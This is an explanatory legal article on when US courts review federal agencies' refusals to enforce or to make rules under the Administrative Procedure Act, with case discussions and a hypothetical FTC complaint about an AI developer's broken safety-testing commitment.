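# Court Review of Agency Inaction and Refused Rulemaking Petitions, and What It Means for Frontier AI

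## What counts as agency inaction, and what law applies to it?

United States law on judicial review of agency inaction determines when a court can make a regulator explain or reconsider a decision not to act. It rests mostly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets how federal agencies make rules and when courts may review their actions or failures to act. Campaigners have used this law to press regulators over greenhouse gases from cars and antibiotics in animal feed. It would also apply if citizens or a state asked a federal agency to make rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the agency refused or never replied.

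A challenger who wins one of these cases usually gets an answer from the agency, or a better-reasoned one, rather than a new regulation, and the answer may still be no.

### Agencies, rules and enforcement

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines an agency as any authority of the US government except Congress, the courts, the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia, and a few special cases such as courts martial. *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020), from the Congressional Research Service, points out that this includes the independent regulatory commissions as well as the executive departments. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it by statute, and a petition cannot expand them.

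Making a rule is different from enforcing one. Section 551(4) of the APA defines a rule as an agency statement of "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Before issuing most binding rules, an agency has to publish a proposal and take public comments. Enforcement usually concerns one party's suspected past violation of an existing law. For example, a food regulator makes a rule when it caps a contaminant in canned fish, and enforces that rule when it sues a cannery for exceeding the cap.

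Doing nothing can count as "agency action". Section 551(13) defines that term to include a rule, an order, a license, a sanction or a form of relief, the denial of any of these, and a "failure to act". The APA lets people sue only over agency action, so without the last phrase an agency could avoid review by staying silent.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a court can compel an agency to act only if the action is discrete and required by law. Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might one day designate as wilderness. A statute required the Bureau to manage the land so as not to impair its suitability for that designation. The Court rejected the claim because the statute set a goal but let the Bureau choose how to meet it. It reasoned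 that if judges could order compliance with such a broad mandate, they would also have to decide, case after case, whether the agency had complied.

The same opinion distinguishes a failure to act from a denial. An agency fails to act when it leaves something undone without formally rejecting anything. A challenger needs to know which has happened because different provisions apply to each.

### The provisions in the order a challenger meets them

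Section 553(e) of the APA requires each agency to give an "interested person" the right to petition it to issue, amend, or repeal a rule. The APA defines "rule" broadly enough that people can also petition for guidance documents and policy statements. In its 1947 manual on the APA, the Justice Department took the view that an agency may limit the right to people whose interests the rule would affect. Section 553(a) exempts some subjects altogether, including military and foreign affairs functions.

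The agency must then respond. Section 555(b), in the National Archives text, requires it to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time" but sets no number of days. Section 555(e) requires prompt notice of a denial and a brief statement of the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is self-explanatory. In *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States, an official study body that advises agencies, recorded complaints from petitioners that explanations were minimal and mostly avoided the substance. It urged agencies, in nonbinding advice, to give fuller reasons and not to cite limited resources or competing priorities by reflex.

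Chapter 7 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2021) sets the rules for getting into court, and section 701(a) contains two bars to review. Under section 701(a)(1), a court may not hear a case to the extent that another statute precludes review. Section 701(a)(2) bars review of decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", which in practice means decisions for which the law gives a judge no standard to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that it reads this second bar "quite narrowly", because the APA presumes that courts can review what agencies do. The major exception is an agency's decision not to enforce, which courts have presumed they cannot review since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

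Section 702 lets a person go to court if agency action has wronged or adversely affected them. It allows orders against the government but not money damages. The challenger must also have standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can redress. This requirement is a serious obstacle when the complaint concerns a future risk.

Unless another statute provides for review, section 704 also requires the action to be final and the challenger to have no other adequate remedy in court. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, an action is final when it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A letter denying a petition normally qualifies. If staff have only written that the matter is under study, there is no final action yet, and the petitioner has to sue over the delay instead.

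Under section 706(1), the court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The *Norton* limits apply here and leave the content of the decision to the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a 1996 statute that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. If the Commission had missed the deadline, a judge could have ordered it to issue the regulations promptly but could not have dictated their terms.

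Section 706(2)(A) requires a court to set aside agency decisions, including denials, that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with ...". In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. The judge can't set a decision aside just because they would have decided differently.

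Those two questions had different answers in the *Regents* case. The Department of Homeland Security had ended a program that deferred the deportation of about 700,000 people who came to the country as children. Everyone in the case agreed that the department could lawfully end the program, but the U.S. Supreme Court still held the decision unlawful. The acting secretary had relied on a legal objection to the benefits that came with deferral, and then ended the deferral too without considering whether to keep it on its own. She had also failed to address how much people had come to rely on the program.

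Courts apply the same test to a refused petition, but more deferentially. According to the Administrative Conference, courts generally do not expect an agency to answer every point in a petition, as long as the record as a whole shows a reasoned response.

### Why the agency's own reasons matter

Under the Chenery principle, a court must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Without this rule, a duty to give two sentences of explanation would mean little, because government lawyers could supply better reasons later.

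The name comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company because it said principles already established by the courts forbade such dealing. The justices found that the courts had established no such principles. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the result. That experience might have justified the order, but the Commission had not based the order on it, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground. Justice Frankfurter's opinion explains that Congress had given the policy judgment to the agency, and a court that supplied the missing judgment would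 be taking over the agency's job.

So the Court sent the case back to the Commission, which is called a remand. The Commission reconsidered the problem and reached the same result, this time justifying it by its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, so the managers lost their stock conversion even though they had won the first case. Anyone who hopes to win a regulation this way could also win in court and then get the same result from the agency.

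Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Regents*, an agency has two choices after a remand. It can explain its original reasoning more fully, or it can make a new decision and give new reasons. It cannot keep the old decision and add new reasons for it, which the department tried to do nine months after ending the program.

Not every mistake leads to a remand, because section 706 also tells courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means overlooking errors that did no harm. The latest Supreme Court case on the point is *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told e-cigarette makers that their marketing plans would be critical, and then rejected applications without reading the plans. It argued that reading them would have changed nothing. The appeals court thought an agency could avoid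 a remand only where the law would have required the same result. The justices unanimously held that this was too strict, because a remand can also be pointless when a decision rests on many sound findings and one bad one. They left the exact test open. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) suggests that the test is hard to settle because the harmless-error rule that courts knew in 1946 would send fewer cases back than the Chenery principle does. A petitioner who finds a gap in a denial letter should therefore expect the agency to argue that the gap made no difference.

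### Three kinds of inaction

| Kind | What happened | Main provisions | How willing courts are to review | What a winner can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement decision | The agency chose not to investigate, sue or penalize a particular party | 701(a)(2) | Rarely willing; they presume they cannot | Usually nothing. If a statute limits the agency's discretion, a fresh decision |
| Refusal of a rulemaking petition | The agency said no to a request for a rule | 553(e), 555(e), 706(2)(A) | Willing, but deferential | A remand for better reasons or a new decision |
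| Silence | The agency never answered, or missed a deadline | 555(b), 706(1) | Willing if the law requires a discrete step, but patient with agencies | An order to decide, without directions on what to decide |

A dispute can move from one row of the table to another. In 1972 an FDA task force concluded that antibiotics in animal feed endangered human health, and the agency announced hearings on withdrawing its approval but never held them. Public interest groups petitioned for withdrawal in 1999 and again in 2005, heard nothing, and sued in 2011, partly over the delay. The FDA then denied both petitions. That ended the delay claim, so the groups amended their complaint to challenge the denials. They won in the trial court, but in 2014 the federal appeals court in New York reversed, holding that the statute left the hearings to the FDA's discretion and that the agency's preference for a voluntary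 program was not arbitrary.

The case also fits the table poorly because withdrawing approval of a drug is neither quite enforcement, since it punishes nobody for a past violation, nor ordinary rulemaking. The dissenting judge thought it at least as close to rulemaking as to enforcement, and would have found the denial arbitrary because the FDA had not addressed the science. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, argues that the majority, by reviewing the denial at all, declined to extend the *Chaney* presumption beyond enforcement. That is a fair inference, though the judges never ruled on the point. The review made no practical difference to the petitioners, because the court upheld the refusal they had waited twelve years to receive.

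### One petition from filing to judgment

In this invented example, Congress has created a Battery Safety Commission and authorized it to set standards for home storage batteries that pose an unreasonable risk of fire. A firefighters' association wants a rule requiring an automatic heat cut-off.

The association first finds out how to file, because requirements vary a good deal between agencies. The FDA wants four copies of certain petitions. Under the Department of Agriculture's rule, *Petitions* in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), a petition goes to the official who issued, or could issue, the regulation in question. The association sends the text of its proposed rule, the section of the statute that authorizes it, and records of 60 fires, including 41 in which the battery met the industry's voluntary standard.

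After eighteen months without an answer, the association sues under section 706(1), relying on the duty in section 555(b) to conclude the matter within a reasonable time. The Administrative Conference has suggested that agencies aim to answer within a stated period, such as 6, 12 or 18 months, but missing such a target breaks no law. The claim fits *Norton* because answering a petition is a discrete step that the law requires, whereas a claim that the Commission had "failed to keep homes safe" would not fit. If the judge finds the delay unreasonable, the association can get at most a deadline for the Commission to answer.

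Before the ruling, the Commission sends a letter denying the petition because "the voluntary standard is working well". The delay claim is now moot, but the association can challenge the denial as a final decision and dispute the reason the Commission gave.

In the second round, the government argues that the association lacks standing and that the statute leaves the choice to the Commission's discretion. Suppose the judge rejects the first argument because the association's members get hurt fighting these fires, and the second because the words "unreasonable risk of fire" give the court a standard to apply. The judge then compares the letter with the record and finds that the letter doesn't mention the 41 fires. At the hearing, the Commission's lawyer argues that cut-offs would add too much to the price of a battery. That may be true and even a good reason to refuse, but the letter doesn't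 mention price, so under Chenery the judge cannot uphold the denial on that ground. The judge sets the denial aside and remands.

Several years after it was filed, the petition is again pending before the Commission. The Commission can start a rulemaking, which would still require a published proposal and public comments. Or it can study the 41 fires, estimate what cut-offs would cost, and deny the petition again in a ten-page letter that a court would probably uphold. If the association had instead asked the Commission to fine one manufacturer whose batteries broke an existing rule, a court would most likely have dismissed the case under section 701(a)(2) without considering the fires.

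## Why can courts rarely review a decision not to enforce?

In the battery example, a court would most likely dismiss the request to fine one manufacturer because courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The challenger can overcome that presumption only by showing that Congress wanted courts to review the decision.

### The prisoners' request to the FDA

The presumption comes from Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Several prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas wrote to the FDA about the drugs. The agency had approved the drugs for the medical uses on their labels, but nobody had approved or tested them for executions. The prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably administer them, so death might not be quick or painless.

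They argued that this broke the federal drug statute because the drugs were misbranded and because the FDA had to approve them as "safe and effective" for their new purpose. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prison administrators, arrange to seize the drugs from prisons, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions.

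The FDA commissioner refused. He thought the agency's authority over this use was unclear and that it should not interfere with state criminal justice in any case. He added that the FDA could decline to act even if its authority were clear. It generally brought such cases only over a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud, and he saw neither.

The prisoners lost in the trial court but won, by a divided vote, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The majority relied on an FDA policy statement describing the agency as "obligated" to investigate unapproved uses that became widespread or endangered the public. They also found the refusal irrational because the FDA had regulated drugs used to euthanize animals.

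All nine justices voted to reverse. The majority said that requiring the FDA to ensure drugs were safe and effective for executions would be an "implausible result." It didn't decide whether the FDA had authority over the drugs, because it held that no court could review the refusal either way.

### The Court's reasons

Rehnquist gave three main reasons for presuming that section 701(a)(2) of the APA bars review of these refusals. One is that before enforcing, an agency has to weigh whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. An agency can't pursue every technical violation, and it knows its own priorities better than a judge does.

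Another reason is that when an agency declines to act, it generally doesn't use force against anyone's liberty or property, which is what courts most often protect people from. When it does act, the action also gives a court something definite to examine. Finally, the refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect. Courts have long left charging decisions to the executive branch because the Constitution makes it responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

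Congress can override the presumption by setting priorities or by limiting the agency's choice of cases. The prisoners could not show that it had. The drug statute "authorized" investigations without requiring them. It also said that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but criminal statutes commonly use those words, and no one thinks they require the government to prosecute every offender. The FDA's policy statement did not help the prisoners either, because the agency had attached it to a rule that it never adopted.

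The prisoners also argued that the ban on misbranding gave judges a standard to apply. The Court called the ban irrelevant because it restricted what drug makers could do without specifying when the FDA should enforce it. A law can therefore impose precise duties on a company and still leave the regulator free to ignore a breach.

In a separate opinion in *Chaney*, Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption against review. He would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it because the agency had said that other problems were more pressing, nobody had offered evidence to the contrary, and the alleged misbranding affected only about 200 people. A court could accept such an explanation in a few lines. He objected that under the majority's rule, a court could not step in even if the agency's claim about limited resources was a sham, or if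 it had acted out of spite or simply ignored the request.

Justice William Brennan joined the majority because he thought agencies make small enforcement decisions constantly and Congress was unlikely to want judges to review them all. He listed cases that the ruling left open, including refusals that violate constitutional rights, refusals to enforce a regulation still in effect, and refusals made in exchange for a bribe.

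### Statutes that limit the agency's choice

Challengers have the best chance when a statute orders the agency to act. Rehnquist's example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member wanted the Secretary of Labor to sue to overturn a union election. The statute said that the Secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and, if he found probable cause to believe that a violation had occurred, "shall" bring a civil action. The Supreme Court held that a judge could review the Secretary's refusal. The Secretary had to supply a statement of reasons, but the judge's review would ordinarily be limited to whether that statement showed the decision to be irrational.

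Death-row prisoners used the same route against the FDA in *Cook v. FDA* (2013). The agency had let states import unapproved thiopental, an anesthetic used in executions. This time the prisoners relied on a part of the drug statute under which imports that appear unapproved or misbranded "shall be refused admission". The D.C. Circuit ruled for the prisoners, holding that those words left the FDA no choice.

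A duty to consider complaints isn't enough to make a refusal to enforce reviewable. The vehicle-safety statute lets anyone petition the Department of Transportation to investigate a suspected defect. The department must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for a denial. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a consumer group had asked the department to reopen an investigation of Ford vehicles whose automatic transmissions could slip from park into reverse. The group relied on a regulation under which the department would grant a petition if there was a reasonable possibility that the investigation would end in an order against the manufacturer.

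The D.C. Circuit first ruled that this phrase gave it a standard to apply. On rehearing it reversed itself, because the regulation left the agency free to weigh its resources and priorities. So a court may refuse to examine an agency's reasons even when a statute gives the public a right to complain, sets a deadline and requires the agency to publish those reasons.

### Refusals based on a supposed lack of power

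A footnote in *Chaney* left open whether courts can review an agency's refusal to act when the agency refuses solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction. Whether Congress gave an agency a power is a legal question of the kind judges routinely answer, and the arguments about priorities don't apply to it. The federal appeals court for the western states relied on this exception in *Montana Air Chapter No. 29 v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1990), when it reviewed a refusal to bring an unfair-labor-practice case.

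The word "solely" makes the exception easy to avoid. The FDA commissioner also doubted his authority, but he added that he would decline to act even if he had it, so the exception did not cover the prisoners' case. Agency lawyers can add the same statement to refusals they draft today.

A 1987 Supreme Court decision about railway unions limits review further. The Court said that an unreviewable decision doesn't become reviewable just because the agency gave a reason that a court could assess. It compared the agency to a prosecutor who drops a case because he thinks the law won't support a conviction. A judge could easily check whether he was right, but the decision still can't be reviewed in court. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the *Chaney* footnote, and the Supreme Court hasn't explained how the two fit together.

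### Abdication and general policies

The same footnote in *Chaney* left open the case of an agency that has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abandons its duties. It cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973) as an example. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had kept sending federal money to segregated schools and colleges, although the civil rights laws required it to secure compliance or start cutting off funds. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to begin enforcement, and courts supervised the department's work until the D.C. Circuit ended the litigation in 1990.

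That victory came before the presumption existed, and few later challengers have won similar cases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order new protections at the Indian Point plant near New York City, including a shutdown, but the Commission refused. In *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held that it could not review the refusal. It found no abdication because the Commission was working on plant security in other ways. An agency that does something about a problem, even if critics consider it far too little, will usually defeat an abdication claim.

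A challenger may be more likely to get review of a general enforcement policy than of a single refusal to enforce, even if the policy falls short of abdication. In *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), a shipping company challenged a single refusal and lost, but the D.C. Circuit distinguished that refusal from a general policy set out in a regulation or a formal statement. A general policy is more likely to rest on an interpretation of the statute than on the facts of one case, and the agency has usually written down its reasoning. In *OSG Bulk Ships v. United States* (1998), the same court reviewed a general policy that let ships built with federal subsidies enter domestic trade, but upheld it against a competitor's challenge.

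### How the presumption defeated a right to sue

Congress seemed to have dealt with the problem for campaign finance. Anyone can file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which needs four votes to pursue it. The FEC has six seats, and members of one party can hold no more than three. If it dismisses a complaint, the person who filed it can ask a court to declare the dismissal "contrary to law". If the court does so, the FEC has 30 days to comply, and if it doesn't, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

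When the Federal Election Commission (FEC) splits evenly on whether to enforce, courts treat the reasons of the commissioners who voted against enforcement as the agency's reasons. This mattered in two cases brought by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog organization. CREW had complained that a political group, the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, broke campaign finance laws. The commissioners who blocked the case noted that the political group no longer existed and that time limits might bar a suit. The D.C. Circuit (2018) held that they had used prosecutorial discretion, which no court could review. The statute said that the FEC "may" bring a civil action, and the judges found nothing in it that limited that choice.

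The second case involved New Models, a defunct nonprofit that CREW said should have registered as a political committee. The commissioners split 2–2, and the two who opposed enforcement used nearly all of a 32-page statement to argue that New Models did not meet the legal definition. In the last paragraph they added that they were also declining "in exercise of" their prosecutorial discretion, and they mentioned the age of the events and the group's inactivity in a footnote of almost 100 words.

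Judge Neomi Rao's 2021 opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* ended the case by holding that the court cannot review the commission's dismissal of a complaint if the dismissal rests "even in part" on discretion. A suit claiming that a dismissal was "contrary to law" can proceed only if the commissioners relied on legal interpretation alone. Judge Patricia Millett dissented, warning that the ruling allows "dangerously easy evasion of judicial review", as quoted by People For the American Way, a progressive advocacy group. Rao replied that a right to review can't depend on how long the commissioners' statement is or where it mentions discretion.

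Rao's position has some merit, because if the commissioners would have dropped the case for its age anyway, correcting their view of the law wouldn't revive it. But the court could not tell whether they would have, and it had ruled out asking. The effect on the complainant, CREW, was also larger than in an ordinary *Chaney* case, because without a declaration that the dismissal was unlawful, CREW could not file the private suit that Congress had provided for cases the FEC wouldn't bring.

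In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the FEC's dismissal of their complaint. The D.C. Circuit cited the case in 2018 as recognizing the FEC's unreviewable discretion. CREW (2021), asking for a rehearing, cited the next page, where the justices treated a refusal to enforce as reviewable. The FEC had relied only on its reading of the statute in *Akins*, so the justices did not have to decide whether courts can review a dismissal when commissioners give both a legal and a discretionary reason.

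The full D.C. Circuit (2022) declined to rehear the New Models case, over a dissent by Millett and Judge Cornelia Pillard. Rao wrote in support that the Constitution itself bars judges from reviewing decisions not to enforce. If that is right, Congress may have little power to authorize such review. *Chaney* suggests otherwise, since it left the question of review to Congress.

A later panel unanimously followed the two CREW rulings. JD Supra's *FEC Update with Matt Petersen* counts this as the third such decision. Another case followed, over two complaints by End Citizens United, a political action committee, about Senator Rick Scott's 2018 campaign and a Super PAC linked to him. The commissioners who opposed enforcement cited discretion for one complaint and legal and evidentiary reasons for the other. According to the FEC's summary, the appeals panel held in January 2024 that it could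 not review the dismissal based on discretion, but it reviewed the other dismissal and upheld it.

In October 2024 the full court threw out that judgment and agreed to rehear the case. In its order (D.C. Circuit, 2024), the court also asked whether "contrary to law" covers arbitrary dismissals, so the rehearing could narrow review as well as widen it. The judges heard argument in February 2025, and more than sixteen months later Reason's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* noted that they still had not ruled. An earlier Reason headline suggested that most of them wanted to make review easier. Until they decide, the 2018 and 2021 rulings remain the law in that court.

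Some complainants have done better when the FEC failed to decide. The gun-safety group Giffords filed complaints about spending by the National Rifle Association (NRA), and the commissioners deadlocked. CREW (2026) explained in a brief supporting Giffords that closing a case takes a majority of the six-member commission, and that three commissioners would not vote to close this one. Because the case was not dismissed, there was no statement invoking discretion. Giffords sued over the failure to act, won, and gained the right to sue NRA affiliates itself. The NRA later tried to undo that judgment. Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected the attempt on September 4, 2026, because the NRA had not been a party to the case. The ruling does not affect the presumption against review.

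### Do the reasons for the presumption hold up?

Critics have disputed the claim that refusing to enforce coerces nobody. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, proposed several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce. He objected partly because the Court protected the companies an agency regulates but not the people Congress meant the regulation to benefit. Marshall had similarly argued that Congress created agencies partly because government inaction can hurt people as badly as government action.

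Courts have a reason to examine an agency's orders more closely than its refusals to enforce, because an order takes a company's money or closes its plant, while a refusal leaves people free to lobby and sometimes to sue the company themselves. Defenders of limited review can point to this difference, but it doesn't explain why a judge should not examine refusals at all, especially where the statute doesn't let the injured person sue the company.

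The comparison with prosecutors is also weaker than it looks. Marshall pointed out that courts do step in when a prosecutor brings charges out of vindictiveness, and that prosecution mostly punishes past conduct, whereas a request to a safety regulator usually aims to prevent an injury. Legal historians he cited think courts accepted broad prosecutorial discretion partly because victims could once prosecute offenders themselves. The constitutional argument remains, but if the executive's duty to carry out the laws forbade all review of non-enforcement, *Dunlop* would be wrong, and the Court in *Chaney* approved of *Dunlop*.

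In *Judicial Review of Agency Inaction* (2004), Lisa Schultz Bressman disputed the idea that voters and the president can be left to correct an agency that does too little. She argued that courts review agencies to prevent arbitrary decisions as well as to keep them politically accountable, and that an agency can favor an interest group as easily by refusing to act as by issuing a rule. She proposed making agencies explain refusals and, in some cases, set standards for them. The FEC cases suggest a practical problem with requiring explanations. Agencies quickly learn which words satisfy a court, and the explanation can become a standard paragraph about limited resources.

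The strongest argument for the presumption against review is that agencies have limited resources. Eric Biber, in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2008), argued that the line between action and inaction explains little and that courts are really deferring to how agencies divide their money and staff. This would justify leaving most refusals alone, because a judge who sees one complaint can't know what the agency would have to drop to pursue it. Even deferential review takes lawyers' time that could have gone into enforcement, and an agency that turns away thousands of complaints could not defend every refusal in court.

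The concern about agency resources supports a narrower rule than the one the D.C. Circuit now applies. An agency that misreads its statute hasn't made a choice about resources, and a judge could correct the reading and let the agency decide again whether the case is worth pursuing. Marshall predicted that courts would treat *Chaney* as a call for this narrower kind of deference. In the FEC cases, the D.C. Circuit instead extended the presumption against review to legal conclusions accompanied by a sentence about discretion.

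### A complaint about an AI developer's safety commitments

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework promising that, before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to help make biological weapons. It then releases a model without testing it. An advocacy group complains to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, but the FTC declines to open a case.

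The group would probably lose in court. Under the FTC's statute, the Commission "shall" issue a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company has deceived people, but only if a proceeding also appears to the Commission to be in the public interest. That condition leaves the FTC to make the judgment that a court would have to review. The labor statute in *Dunlop* had no such condition.

A very specific promise would not change this. If the framework named the tests and the date, the group could more easily prove that the developer broke its promise, but those details, like the misbranding ban in *Chaney*, bind the developer, not the regulator. Showing that the danger was enormous would not help either, because Rehnquist expressly rejected the idea that courts should step in when the interests at stake are important enough, and left that decision to Congress.

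The group's ability to challenge the FTC's refusal could depend on how the FTC worded it. If the FTC wrote only that it had no power over promises in voluntary safety frameworks, the group could argue that the refusal rested solely on a supposed lack of jurisdiction. If the FTC also cited limited staff, that argument would probably fail in the D.C. Circuit. If the FTC instead announced that it would never treat a broken safety framework as deception, the group could challenge the announcement as a general policy under *Crowley*, provided it had standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to sue for more immigration arrests. A complaint to California's attorney general under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would fall outside the APA, which covers only federal agencies.

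The group might at least be entitled to a short explanation under section 555(e), which Marshall thought may have applied to the prisoners' letter. But a court that cannot review the refusal would not judge whether the explanation was sound.

The group could also petition the FTC for a rule on how AI developers may advertise their safety testing. If the FTC refused, the presumption would not apply. A footnote in *Chaney* notes that the prisoners had sought only enforcement, so the case did not involve a refusal to make a rule.

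## What did Massachusetts v. EPA require of an agency that refuses to make a rule?

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, a question *Chaney* had left open. It also held that the agency must base its refusal on reasons relevant under its statute. The D.C. Circuit had been reviewing such refusals since before *Chaney*, and the Supreme Court borrowed part of that court's reasoning.

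### Earlier cases on pay television and show horses

In *WWHT v. FCC* (1981), companies that broadcast subscription television over the air had asked the Federal Communications Commission to make cable systems carry their scrambled signals. The Commission declined to start a rulemaking, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. The court held that judges can review an agency's refusal of a petition unless Congress clearly meant to bar review. But it reasoned that an agency's choice of which rules to work on depends mostly on policy and how it uses its staff, so a court should overturn a refusal only in rare and compelling circumstances.

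The court's example of such circumstances was *Geller v. FCC* (1979). The Commission had adopted cable rules as part of a compromise meant to help a copyright bill pass Congress. After the bill passed, the Commission refused to reconsider whether the rules still served any purpose, and the court ordered it to reconsider.

*Chaney* cast doubt on this approach, because Rehnquist's points about priorities and the absence of force seemed to apply to rulemaking as well.

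The D.C. Circuit addressed that doubt in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987). A 1970 statute bars people from showing "sored" horses, whose trainers have deliberately injured their front legs so that the pain makes them step higher. The Department of Agriculture's rules banned some chains and other devices on horses' legs but allowed lighter ones. A veterinary study at Auburn University later found that permitted devices could also injure horses. The association asked for stricter rules, and the department refused.

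The court declined to extend the *Chaney* presumption to an agency's refusal to make a rule. Such refusals are less frequent than decisions not to enforce, and they are more likely to depend on a point of law than on the facts of one case. They also come with a public explanation that a judge can examine.

In this case the Secretary of Agriculture had explained his refusal in two sentences. He said little more than that he had considered the study and thought the existing rules were the best way to enforce the law. The court found this inadequate, partly because he seemed to have overlooked that Congress wanted to end soring altogether. It sent the matter back for a better explanation or a new rulemaking.

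### The greenhouse gas petition

On October 20, 1999, a group of 19 private organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit new motor vehicles' emissions of four greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide, according to Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion. The petitioners included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and several solar energy associations.

The petitioners relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, under which the head of EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that in his judgment contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The act defines welfare to include effects on weather and climate. EPA's own general counsel had concluded in 1998 that the agency had the power to regulate carbon dioxide, and his successor repeated that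 view to a congressional committee two weeks before the petition arrived.

EPA waited fifteen months before asking for public comments, and received more than 50,000 in five months. Meanwhile, the White House asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, what was certain and uncertain about climate change. The Council concluded in 2001 that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and raising temperatures. But it also wrote that a causal link between the gases and the climate changes of the 20th century "cannot be unequivocally established". EPA relied heavily on that sentence when it denied the petition on September 8, 2003.

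EPA's first reason for refusing was that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. It noted that Congress had known about climate change when it last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990, yet had declined to adopt binding limits and asked for more research. Congress had written a detailed scheme for another global problem, the thinning of the ozone layer. EPA also cited a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco, and argued that limits on greenhouse gases would have even greater economic and political consequences. Finally, it said that the only practical way to cut carbon dioxide from cars was to improve their fuel economy, a job Congress had given to the Department of Transportation.

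EPA's second ground was that limits would be unwise even if it could impose them. EPA accepted that human activity had greatly increased greenhouse gas concentrations, but it thought the link to rising temperatures was too uncertain. It described regulating cars as a "piecemeal approach" that would conflict with the President's plan for voluntary cuts, new technology and further research. It also thought limits might weaken his efforts to persuade developing countries to reduce their own emissions.

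In *Chaney*, the FDA commissioner also gave two reasons for refusing to act: his authority was unclear, and he would decline to use it in any case. The second reason helped to shield his refusal to enforce from review. EPA's second reason did not protect its refusal to make a rule, and the courts reviewed that reason too.

### Three opinions in the D.C. Circuit

Twelve states, three cities and many environmental groups challenged the denial in the D.C. Circuit, while ten other states and several trade associations supported EPA. In 2005 each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

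In his opinion, which appears in FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, et al., Petitioners v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Raymond Randolph assumed that EPA had the authority and asked only whether it had properly declined to use it. In his view, the words "in his judgment" let EPA weigh the kinds of policy considerations that Congress weighs when deciding whether to pass a law. He based this on *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 decision in which the same court upheld limits on lead in gasoline. On this reading, EPA could properly consider foreign negotiations, voluntary programs and the inefficiency of starting with cars, along with the uncertain science.

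Judge David Sentelle thought nobody in the case had standing, because global warming harms humanity at large. He lost that point, so he voted with Randolph to reject the challenge, the outcome closest to the one he wanted. Judge David Tatel dissented because he thought that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases and that EPA's policy concerns did not justify its refusal.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

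In April 2007 the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas threatened its coast, and then adopted the distinction the D.C. Circuit had drawn in *American Horse*. Justice Stevens wrote that courts can review a refusal to make a rule, although the review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential".

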